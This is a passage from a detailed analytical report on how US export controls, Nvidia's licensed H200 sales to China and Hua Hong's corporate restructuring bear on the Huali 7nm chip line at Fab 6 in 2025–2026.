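The department can send a letter faster than it can write a rule, but a letter binds only the companies that receive it. A small American supplier without a letter could legally keep selling to Fab 6 under the old conditions, at least until it had reason to know about the 7nm line. After the Reuters stories, most suppliers would find it hard to claim they didn't know about the line.

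In 2022, the department had sent similar letters to the same three toolmakers, restricting their shipments to advanced Chinese plants, and to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD about sales of their top AI chips to China. Those restrictions later became published rules that applied to more companies. Freifeld writes that under the Trump administration the department has sent such letters fairly often but has not always turned them into regulations. By early December, the department did not appear to have published a rule about the two Hua Hong plants, and there appeared to be no report that it had withdrawn the letters.

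### Whether Hua Hong can get the machines elsewhere

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the letters "an overdue and welcome first step". But he told Freifeld that they would have no effect unless they covered everything the American toolmakers ship, including from their overseas subsidiaries.

The problem he describes arises because US export rules mostly apply to goods rather than companies. A machine built in California needs a licence wherever it is shipped from, but one built by a subsidiary in Asia may not, unless it contains enough American parts or falls under a special rule for foreign-made products. American toolmakers do much of their manufacturing abroad, and Applied is building a new manufacturing hub in Singapore, according to Dolphin Research's *AMAT (Trans)* (2026), a transcript of the company's May results call.

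The gap may be smaller than McGuire feared. Existing rules cover some foreign-made machines bound for advanced Chinese plants. KLA explains in a quarterly filing from the end of April that the rules also limit what Americans may do to support such plants, even with goods outside US jurisdiction. If officials now treat Fab 6 as an advanced plant, these rules might stop many shipments from subsidiaries. The letters are not public, so nobody outside the government and the companies can check.

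American toolmakers have good reason to stay well within export rules. Applied recently reached a $252.5 million settlement with the Commerce Department over past shipments to SMIC, according to longyield's *applied materials and the angstrom*. KLA also told investors that US customs officers had recently held up some of its products bound for China because of questions about the customer or the products' capabilities.

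Foreign competitors are a bigger gap in the controls. Freifeld noted that Hua Hong might be able to replace American tools with foreign or Chinese ones. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Lam and Applied in etching and deposition. In November 2025, Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, complained that foreign rivals were still selling to Chinese companies that Applied could not serve, S and Chakravarty reported for Reuters. He has an interest in saying so, because allied controls as strict as America's would help Applied compete.

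Hua Hong has good Japanese and Chinese alternatives for etching machines, but far fewer for inspection machines, KLA's speciality. KLA's letter may therefore hurt Huali more than Lam's, although a fab buys far more etching machines than inspection machines.

Switching to even a good replacement machine takes time at Fab 6. If engineers have tuned a process step on a Lam machine, they have to find new settings for a Tokyo Electron one, run test wafers and check that the results match. Hua Hong has more machines to buy for Fab 8a, but it can choose Japanese and Chinese ones from the start and build the plant's process around them.

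### What the letters cost American toolmakers

On the day of the report, Lam's shares fell 3.1 per cent, KLA's 4.7 per cent and Applied's 5.8 per cent. All three depend heavily on China, which provided about 35 per cent of Lam's recent quarterly revenue and about 30 per cent of Applied's, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026). Most of that revenue comes from other Chinese customers, so investors may have been more worried about what the US government would do next than about the two plants.

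One of Freifeld's sources said that US suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a plant under construction or converting to more advanced chips. Huali's first 7nm line is too small to account for that, with perhaps $480 million of equipment from all suppliers. Assuming American companies supplied half the equipment, a loss of $2 billion would imply a total order of $4 billion, enough for 25,000 wafers a month at the same equipment cost per unit of capacity. The source was probably thinking of Fab 8a, a much larger conversion of Fab 6, or both.

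The companies told investors much less. KLA's executives had not finished reviewing the letter but called its effect on their forecasts for the June quarter and for 2026 "fairly immaterial". When an analyst asked Applied's management in mid-May whether the controls would broaden, Dickerson declined to discuss specific controls and said the company's forecasts reflected all relevant factors. Applied expected its business in China to be flat or slightly up in 2026. Six months earlier, it had expected Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment to fall that year, according to TrendForce.

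"Billions" and "fairly immaterial" can both be right. A new plant buys its equipment over several years and from many suppliers, so any one company loses little in a single quarter. The toolmakers were also selling everything they could make. Applied's managers said their supply chain, not demand, was holding back growth, and KLA also warned of capacity constraints. In that market, a company can often sell a machine meant for Hua Hong to someone else, so the letters would cost American companies more in a downturn.

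Later results are consistent with this. KLA reported record revenue of $3.66 billion for the June quarter, slightly above the middle of its forecast range, and $4.14 billion for the September quarter, according to I-Connect007. Only Lam's figures look like a possible effect of the letters. China's share of its revenue fell from 34 per cent in the March quarter to 26 per cent in the June quarter, according to Lam Research's results for those quarters. Its sales to China almost certainly fell too, because its total revenue would have had to grow by 31 per cent in three months to keep them level. However, Lam also sells to SMIC and the Chinese memory makers, whose orders can easily change by more than two Hua Hong plants would buy in a quarter.

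### China's response

Hua Hong did not immediately respond to Freifeld. The Chinese government's most prominent protests in 2026 were about other measures. On 4 June its commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting global supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). The ministry was answering a question about a US move to close "regulatory loopholes" in chip controls, which was separate from the Hua Hong letters.

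The "loopholes" involved finished chips. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued guidance that companies based in China need licences for advanced chips even when their foreign units buy them. Trade lawyers saw this more as a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026). China's foreign ministry protested again on 17 November, this time over a rule on remote access to advanced chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

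Beijing may have kept quieter about the letters because the United States never announced them and a strong protest would have drawn attention to a confidential project. The letters also came just before Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Beijing in May, and neither side would have wanted to endanger that meeting.

### Do equipment controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Chinese state media often argue that export controls are self-defeating. *Higher walls, stronger innovation*, a commentary promoted beside Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), is a typical example. The argument has a plausible mechanism. A chipmaker that can buy a proven machine from Lam has little reason to risk its wafers on an unproven Chinese one. If Washington blocks the sale, the Chinese supplier gets the order and the production experience it needs to improve its next machine.

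KLA similarly warned investors in its April filing that US controls could "make it easier for our China-based competitors" to develop products and take market share. KLA would benefit from looser controls, and companies list many risks that never materialise, but KLA knows its Chinese competitors well.

Supporters of the controls can reply that China was replacing foreign machines anyway. SiCarrier was already helping Huali with its 7nm research in 2025, when Fab 6 could still buy most American tools, so the April letters can't have started the switch to Chinese machines. This is a weaker defense of the whole series of controls since 2020. Huali knew by 2025 that it could lose its American suppliers as soon as its 7nm work became known, so it had good reason to try Chinese machines early.

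A better reply is that the controls are meant to buy time, and that Chinese substitutes take years to catch up. Hua Hong's history partly supports this. In 2020 the group reported good progress on a 14nm process, but it never publicly offered one. In 2023, after the United States had restricted equipment for 14nm plants, He Hui of the consultancy Omdia said that a Hua Hong subsidiary had planned a 14nm logic process but was not pursuing it for the time being, because of "high risks" and because it could not get the tools (South China Morning Post, *Hua Hong Semiconductor gets state backing for US$6.7 billion wafer fab*).

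That is one outside analyst's judgement, and the "high risks" might have been commercial. But if the lack of tools was decisive, the controls delayed Hua Hong's move to fin transistors by roughly two or three years rather than preventing it. When the group tried again in 2025, it aimed for 7nm, had Huawei's help and was working with Chinese toolmakers.

The controls seem to have slowed Hua Hong down and pushed it towards Chinese suppliers. Whether that benefits the United States overall depends on how fast those suppliers improve. In etching, Chinese companies are probably close enough to their foreign competitors that further restrictions would mostly bring them more customers. They are much further behind in inspection and lithography, so losing foreign machines there would hurt Huali for longer.

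Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, supports stricter controls but wrote that the United States could not fully stop China from building up its foundries. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) recommends closing the gaps left by allies. Burnham suggested threatening to use the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to foreign goods made with American technology and previously cut off Huawei's supply from TSMC.

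### Other US measures since 2025

The United States has also loosened its equipment controls. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List and certain other blacklists. It suspended this Affiliates Rule for one year in November, after talks between Trump and Xi. Applied Materials expected the suspension to restore about $600 million of sales in its 2026 financial year.

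The Affiliates Rule did not directly threaten Hua Hong, because the group's owner, the Shanghai government, is not on the Entity List. But the rule's suspension shows that equipment controls can be part of a trade deal, and the department could withdraw unpublished letters more easily than a rule.

A listing would have hurt Hua Hong much more than the letters. In November 2025 the Pentagon reportedly considered adding the company to a separate list of Chinese military companies, according to FDD. As of late April 2026, neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under trade sanctions, and no listing appears to have been reported since.

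### The MATCH Act and the allies

No Dutch or Japanese restriction aimed at Hua Hong appears to have followed the April letters. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act that month to change this. The bill would ban exports of immersion machines to China, name Hua Hong, SMIC, Huawei and the leading Chinese memory makers as restricted companies, and press allies to adopt the same controls.

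Supporters tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China, apparently including the MATCH Act, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*).

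On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of export-control bills to the final defense package. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report describing them as restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills. The most important of these, the AI Overwatch Act, covers finished AI chips, not the machines that make them.

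Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the MATCH Act was too broad, needed changes and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026). He still expected enough political support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

Dutch Prime Minister Jetten and his foreign trade minister, Sjoerdsma, had promised to do everything in their power to have the bill scrapped, and Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week for talks. They argue that the Dutch government should decide what Dutch companies export. ASML also has a lot to lose, because about a fifth of its revenue comes from China. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions together instead of having one country impose them. The bill could also affect the Japanese toolmakers Canon, Nikon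 and Tokyo Electron.

For Hua Hong, the MATCH Act would matter more than the April letters because it could cut off foreign suppliers that the letters don't cover. If Congress delays the act until 2027, Huali's American supplies will be restricted when its 7nm line is due to start, but it will still be able to buy Japanese machines and some Dutch ones legally.

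## 2025 to 2026: Nvidia sales to China reopen in part while Beijing favours domestic chips

In 2026 the Trump administration stopped shipments of chipmaking machines to Hua Hong but let Nvidia sell more powerful AI chips to Chinese companies. Both policies could hurt Huali's 7nm project. The halt in shipments makes the production line harder to equip, and the Nvidia sales could shrink the line's market, since an internet company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei or Biren. So far the effect on the market has been small, mainly because the Chinese government kept most of the Nvidia chips out.

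### Washington reopens the market

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). The H20 was a weaker processor that Nvidia had designed to stay within US export limits. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. But Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia that summer about alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

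In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi, Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell. The Commerce Department issued a rule allowing the sales the next month, after long lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

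That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse a licence, and now they would decide case by case. The rule covers chips below two ceilings. One is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The other is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, where

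TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B300 performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, so it remains barred from sale to China.

An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- It may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
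- It must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers.
- An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the testing condition requires Nvidia to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. The US government collects a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the US.

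The rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. Under its terms, ByteDance therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s at a site in Beijing than at one in Malaysia.

### How many H200s reached Chinese buyers

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*), so the licences might have covered a million in all, but far fewer arrived.

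Reuters noted in its March story on Hua Hong that Beijing had been urging companies to buy Chinese chips even as the US eased its controls. By August, Beijing was allowing H200 imports case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that Hong Kong, where those chips were supposed to stay, didn't have enough electricity to run them.

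The public evidence on deliveries consists of a few scattered figures:

| Date in 2026 | Source of the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls | "Minimal exports" of H200s so far |
| 19 August | Reuters | About 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent |
| Early November | Reuters | About 600,000 in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting import approval |
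| 17 November | Nvidia | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October |
| 18 November | Reuters | About 10,000 each for "several" large internet companies |

Kessler was testifying to Congress, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). His count included both Hong Kong and the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, names the first buyers.

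ByteDance and Tencent account for about 20,000 chips. If "several" means between three and seven companies, mainland buyers had received 30,000 to 70,000 by mid-November. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales suggests a similar total. It would pay for 80,000 to 96,000 H200s at an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, and some of those may have stayed in Hong Kong. Tens of thousands is therefore a reasonable estimate for the mainland, and 100,000 is probably too high.

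The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. At the same prices they would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, at least six times the reported figure. Earlier sales can't make up the difference, because Kessler's testimony rules out large shipments before mid-July. Nvidia may not have counted chips as sold while they sat in storage, or some may have come from outside the licensing arrangement. The 600,000 figure may also be wrong. A stock of 60,000 would fit the reported sales well, though nothing else suggests a misprint.

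By late August, Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China but was forecasting no data-centre revenue from the country, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. The $2.4 billion that followed was about 2 per cent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Huang had resigned the week before. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The reason may have been political, since Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. If a large stock really was stuck in Hong Kong, Nvidia also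 had a commercial reason to stop adding to it.

### The H200 and Huawei's Ascend 950

Chinese companies had good reasons to want the H200. The Ascend figures below come from Epoch AI and the H200 figures from Nvidia. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

| | Nvidia H200 | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit compute | About 2 petaflops | 1 petaflop | 1 petaflop |
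| 4-bit compute | No dedicated support | 2 petaflops | 2 petaflops |
| Memory | 141 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Timing | Licensed deliveries from mid-2026 | Mass production since early 2026 | Due in the fourth quarter of 2026 |

The two Ascend versions have the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper, slower kind than HBM, because Huawei could not get enough HBM.

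Bandwidth matters most when a language model is writing its answer. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. An H200 can read 80 GB of weights at most 60 times a second, a 950DT 50 times and a 950PR 20 times. These limits are also the most tokens per second each chip could write for a single user. In practice, operators serve many users with each read, but the chip with more bandwidth keeps its advantage.

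Slow memory matters less during prefill, the stage when the chip reads the user's prompt. The chip can process many tokens at once, so it does far more arithmetic for every byte it reads from memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage. A company could use 950PRs for prefill and other chips for writing the response, but the 950DT, Huawei's own chip for writing, was not due until the end of 2026. For most of that year, the H200 was competing with the 950PR and the older 910C.

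The comparison is less one-sided for some buyers. Hopper chips such as the H200 have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the Ascend 950 can match the H200's peak compute on models that work well at 4 bits. Huawei's lower price also narrows the gap. If a 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, the H200 gives about 30 to 60 per cent more 8-bit compute per dollar, but the 950DT gives somewhat more bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also connects more chips into one fast system. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the previous generation's chips across 16 racks.

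Software is probably the main reason many developers prefer Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Most AI code runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI expects the real performance gap to be wider than the specifications suggest, because Huawei's Ascend chips are idle more of the time. A developer who switches also has to pay engineers to rewrite and retest working code.

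### Do sales of Nvidia chips slow Chinese chipmaking?

Huang's case for selling to China depends on this attachment to Nvidia's software. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they will keep writing for CUDA, and Huawei will lose both revenue and the demanding users whose complaints would help it improve CANN. With fewer orders from Huawei, Chinese foundries would have less money and less practice.

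Critics in Washington wanted to limit the computing power of Chinese AI developers and thought the H200 sales gave away some of the American lead. An H200 can do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as the best chip Huawei can make, and China could not produce enough of Huawei's chips. The critics could also argue that Beijing, which decides who may import, can let in just enough Nvidia chips for its best developers and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei.

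The more H200 sales take orders from Huawei, the less they add to China's computing power. When a company buys an H200 instead of an Ascend, Huawei loses an order and China's computing power grows only by the difference between the two chips. China gains the H200's full computing power, and no chipmaker loses an order, if the company is already buying every Ascend it can get. Which case applies depends on whether Chinese chipmakers have chips left to sell.

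Nvidia's H200 sales to China mostly did not displace domestic chips in 2026. In July, Chinese chip designers were competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity, and Biren's first-half revenue was about 20 times that of a year earlier. Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship nearly twice as many Ascend chips in 2026 as in 2025. A few tens of thousands of H200s could hardly have taken many sales from these companies, so most of the H200s probably added to China's computing power, as the critics feared. The addition was small, however, since 50,000 H200s would equal about 6 per cent of the computing power in Huawei's expected output for the year.

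This is a weak test of Huang's argument, because he assumed Chinese companies would be free to buy. Beijing's behaviour is some evidence that he was right about the effect of imports. Chinese AI companies badly needed computing power, but officials still held back chips that would have provided it, presumably because they expected large imports to damage domestic suppliers. They may have had other motives, such as security worries or bargaining with Washington. But their behaviour also makes the argument much less useful as a guide to US policy, since the United States cannot keep Chinese developers on Nvidia chips that Beijing will not let in.

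Washington's changing export policy also weakened CUDA's lock-in. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Washington restricted Nvidia's H20, released it and then opened the way for the H200. By November 2026, Nvidia had stopped shipping. A Chinese company that relied only on CUDA would have risked losing its supply each time, so it has a reason to make its software work on Huawei's Ascend chips even if it prefers Nvidia's.

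James said the H200 came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market. This may be true of purchases inside China, but Chinese developers were also using Nvidia chips abroad. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 and using GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. If Kratsios was right, one of China's leading developers was still using Nvidia hardware better than anything it could legally import, and Beijing's limits on H200s had done little to move it to Huawei.

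### The November rule on overseas data centres

American rules already covered part of this route. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* explains that chips sent to Chinese companies' foreign units have required a licence since November 2023. But a Chinese developer could still rent computing time from someone else's data centre.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets such rentals. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data-centre owners outside China must now consider who their customers are before installing new Nvidia chips.

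Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

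The rule can't have caused all of this. Z.AI was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Moonshot's estimate is for a complete loss of access, which had not happened. And both companies might gain if Washington believed, or Beijing worried, that the restrictions were hurting them. But data centres in Asia were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Weaker Chinese demand would explain the fall, though prices may have been dropping for other reasons.

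Congress may go further. The AI Overwatch Act, still pending on 3 December, would ban Blackwell sales to China. The January rule already excludes chips as powerful as the B300 from case-by-case review, so a ban would mainly stop this or a later administration from relaxing the policy without Congress. A ban limited to Blackwell would not affect H200 sales.

### Demand for a second 7nm foundry

Huali began its 7nm research in 2025, before Trump agreed to H200 sales, and was still planning to expand the line three months after he did. The prospect of competition from Nvidia evidently did not stop the project. It might have made Huali or its customers more cautious about the line's eventual size, but there is no public evidence of this.

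The number of wafers needed to replace H200s gives an idea of how much business is at stake. An H200 does as much 8-bit arithmetic as two Ascend 950s, which together contain four logic dies of about 400 mm² each. A wafer holds about 140 such dies. At the 28 per cent yield in the earlier example, which assumed 0.32 defects per cm², each wafer would give 39 good dies. Replacing 50,000 H200s would then take about 5,100 wafers, less than two months' work for a line that runs 3,000 a month. Replacing 600,000 would take about 61,000 wafers, or 20 months.

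The H200s that have reached the mainland make almost no difference to Huali, but the reported stock in Hong Kong could. Beijing controls whether those chips get in, so its import policy matters more to Huali's sales than Nvidia's decision to stop shipping. Chinese officials would be more likely to admit the chips if developers became desperate for computing power, and the November rule makes such desperation more likely. The rule also pushes developers towards Ascend and Biren chips, so it could help or hurt Huali overall.

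Strong demand for Chinese AI chips will not necessarily lead to orders for Huali's wafers. If Huawei has too little HBM, extra logic dies will sit in storage until more memory arrives. Huawei could immediately order more dies from a second foundry for designs that use ordinary memory, like the 950PR, but these chips compare worst with an H200.

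## August 2025 to December 2026: who owns the 7nm plant

If Huali wins orders for 7nm chips, almost none of the profit will reach shareholders in Hua Hong Semiconductor, the group's listed company. Investors who bought its shares on the March report could easily have thought otherwise, because Reuters had linked the 7nm work at Huali Microelectronics to Hua Hong Semiconductor's plan to buy Huali and raise 7.56 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion).

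The company for sale was Shanghai Huali Microelectronics (Huali Micro), which had split in two the previous August. The part for sale had only the older plant, Fab 5.

### How Fab 6 left Huali Micro

Huali Micro used to run Fab 5 and own a subsidiary, Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing, or Huali IC. On 26 June 2025 its shareholders voted to divide the company. Huali Micro kept its own factory business, and a new company took over its stakes in other companies, along with the related staff and debts. Huali Micro received its new business licence on 21 August, according to *独立财务顾问报告* (2026), a report by Guotai Haitong, the broker that advised on the purchase. Hua Hong Semiconductor's half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), also dates the split to August 2025.

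The remaining business was small and fairly old. Huali Micro has no subsidiaries and owns no buildings. Its one production line, in a factory it rents from a Hua Hong Semiconductor subsidiary, can process 38,000 wafers a month.

The link between Huali IC and Fab 6 has to be inferred, but the evidence is strong. Fab 6 sells 28nm and 22nm chips. In a supplementary legal opinion, *补充法律意见书* (2026), the law firm Llinks found that all the group's foundry work below 40nm belongs to an unnamed "Company A" and two companies it controls, Huali IC and an unnamed "Company B". Company B was still at an early stage of building its plant in 2024, whereas Fab 6 had been running since 2018. Huali IC was already processing wafers for Huali Micro. The funding also fits, since Huali Micro's owners agreed to invest another 14 billion yuan in the company late in 2016, just before construction of Fab 6 began.

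Company A is probably the new company created by the split, since it now controls Huali Micro's former subsidiary. On that reading, the ownership looks like this:

- The Shanghai government owns **Hua Hong Group**.
  - The group controls **Hua Hong Semiconductor** with about 24 per cent of the shares.
    - Hua Hong Semiconductor owns all of **Huali Micro**, which runs Fab 5.
  - The group also controls **Company A**.
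    - Company A controls **Huali IC**, which almost certainly holds Fab 6.
    - Company A also controls **Company B**, which was building a plant in 2024.

Company B may be the owner of Fab 8a, the newer of the two plants in the US letters. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *审核问询函回复* (2026), its reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, reports that Company B paid Huali Micro 471 million yuan for a technology licence in 2024 and that December leased some five-year-old machines from Huali Micro for a research project. These details show that Company B was developing a manufacturing process, but not which one or where.

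The same reply names 15 other companies under the group's control, including a distributor and a property manager, and withholds only these two names. The group evidently considers its advanced chipmaking sensitive, but it would have reason to hide either a 28nm or a 7nm expansion from Washington.

### Why the listed company bought only Fab 5

When Hua Hong Semiconductor listed in Shanghai, it promised to stop competing with its sister company, Huali Micro. Buying Huali Micro kept that promise, because both companies made 65/55nm and 40nm chips. The purchase also split the group's processes simply, with those at 40nm and above in the listed company and finer ones in Company A. Fab 6 ran finer processes, so it belonged in Company A whether or not it had a 7nm project.

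Hua Hong Semiconductor argued in its reply that the two sides would not compete because every foundry plant has a fixed process range, chosen when the plant is built. Taken literally, this would rule out converting Fab 6 from 28nm to 7nm. But the company also wrote in the reply that Fab 5's range changed from 90–45nm to 65–40nm in 2020, so a plant's range can evidently change.

Hua Hong Semiconductor bought 97.4988 per cent of Huali Micro for 8.268 billion yuan, completing the purchase in September 2026. One of its subsidiaries already held the other 2.5012 per cent. The four sellers were the group, a Shanghai chip fund, the second national chip fund (known as Big Fund II) and a newer Shanghai state-backed fund. Hua Hong Semiconductor paid them with 190,768,392 new shares at 43.34 yuan each, and no cash apart from rounding.

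The valuation date was 31 August 2025, ten days after Huali Micro received its new licence, so the price did not include Fab 6. Appraisers compared Huali Micro with similar companies and valued the whole company at 8.48 billion yuan, more than four times the book value of its net assets.

Hua Hong Semiconductor then sold 59,005,825 more shares to outside investors at 128.06 yuan each and registered them on 3 December, according to its listing notice, *新增股份上市公告书（摘要）* (2026). That raised almost exactly the 7.556 billion yuan it had planned. The new investors paid nearly three times the price at which the sellers of Huali Micro had received their shares, because the company had fixed the earlier price in 2025. Hopes for 7nm may explain some of the rise in the share price since then, but chip stocks had also risen generally and the company's profits had grown.

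### What the new money is for

The reply to the exchange sets out how the company may spend the 7.556 billion yuan:

| Purpose | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| A new line for finishing camera sensors at Huali Micro | 2,530 |
| Replacing and upgrading machines at Fab 5 | 765 |
| Developing a process for power-management chips at Huali Micro | 562 |
| Repaying debt | 675 |
| Working capital and advisers' fees | 3,025 |

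None of these is a 7nm project. The camera-sensor line will flip and thin wafers so that light reaches the sensors from behind, which makes the sensors more sensitive. The power-management process combines analogue, digital and high-voltage circuits on one chip. The last two items are the least specific, but only Hua Hong Semiconductor and its wholly owned subsidiaries may spend that money, which excludes Company A and Huali IC.

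Some of the money will still reach Huali IC, which currently does Huali Micro's camera-sensor work, because Huali Micro plans to buy some of its specialised machines. The machines originally cost 559 million yuan, and even at that price they would take up only 7 per cent of the money raised. Huali IC could spend the proceeds on anything, including 7nm equipment. If the machines are in Fab 6, selling them would also free clean-room space there, since Huali IC has no other customers for this work. Huali Micro expects to finish its own line in 2027.

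### Who pays for the 7nm line

The money for Fab 6 probably comes mainly from the state. Huali Micro raised capital twice before the split, in November 2023 and April 2025. Guotai Haitong's report gives only the resulting percentages, but they are enough to estimate the amounts. The Shanghai chip fund held 8.8 billion yuan of Huali Micro's registered capital, the sum that shareholders formally commit to a company, and did not take part in either round. If its holding did not change, the total was

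registered capital = 8.8 billion yuan / the fund's share

The fund's share was 39.87 per cent in 2019, 30.98 per cent after the first round and 15.72 per cent after the second. Because the fund invested in neither round, these shares imply that the total rose from 22.1 billion to 28.4 billion and then to 56.0 billion yuan. Hua Hong Semiconductor's subsidiary, which held 1.4 billion yuan, also invested in neither round, and the same calculation for its shares gives almost identical totals.

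Shareholders added about 27.6 billion yuan (about $4 billion) of registered capital in April 2025. The group provided roughly 20.3 billion of it, the newer Shanghai fund 4.5 billion and Big Fund II 2.8 billion. Four months later, the split left Huali Micro with only 2.0 billion yuan of registered capital. Nearly all the rest presumably went to the new company.

Huali reportedly began its 7nm research that year. The sum equals about 70 per cent of the original budget for Fab 6 and is more than eight times the estimated equipment cost of a first 7nm line, so most of it must be for something else, such as a larger expansion or Company B's plant. The plan for the money may also be older than the 7nm project, because the 2025 round used an appraisal numbered 2023.

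Huali IC may also have bank loans, subsidies or advance payments from customers such as Huawei, which these figures leave out. It does not appear to publish accounts that would show them.

### What the listed company's shareholders own

Hua Hong Semiconductor's shareholders may indirectly own a small part of the 7nm line. When Huali Micro split, the new company had the same shareholders in the same proportions, so Hua Hong Semiconductor's subsidiary received about 2.5 per cent of the new company. The subsidiary may have sold this stake since, or later investors may have diluted it.

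A 2.5 per cent stake in the roughly 54 billion yuan of capital that left Huali Micro would be worth about 1.35 billion yuan at face value. All of Hua Hong Semiconductor's shares would be worth about 254 billion yuan at the December issue price. A shareholder would therefore have about half a yuan in the new company for every 100 yuan of Hua Hong Semiconductor shares. The stake might be worth more than face value if the 7nm line succeeds, but its value would have to multiply many times to matter much to shareholders.

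The shareholders carry more of the project's risk. If the April letters from the US cover all of Huali, they now restrict supplies to one of the listed company's plants. At the end of 2025, Huali Micro held 299 million yuan of spare parts, much of it as a reserve in case trade disputes cut off supplies. If the US government put the whole group on the Entity List because of Fab 6, that would also hurt the listed company's plants.

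### The third-quarter results

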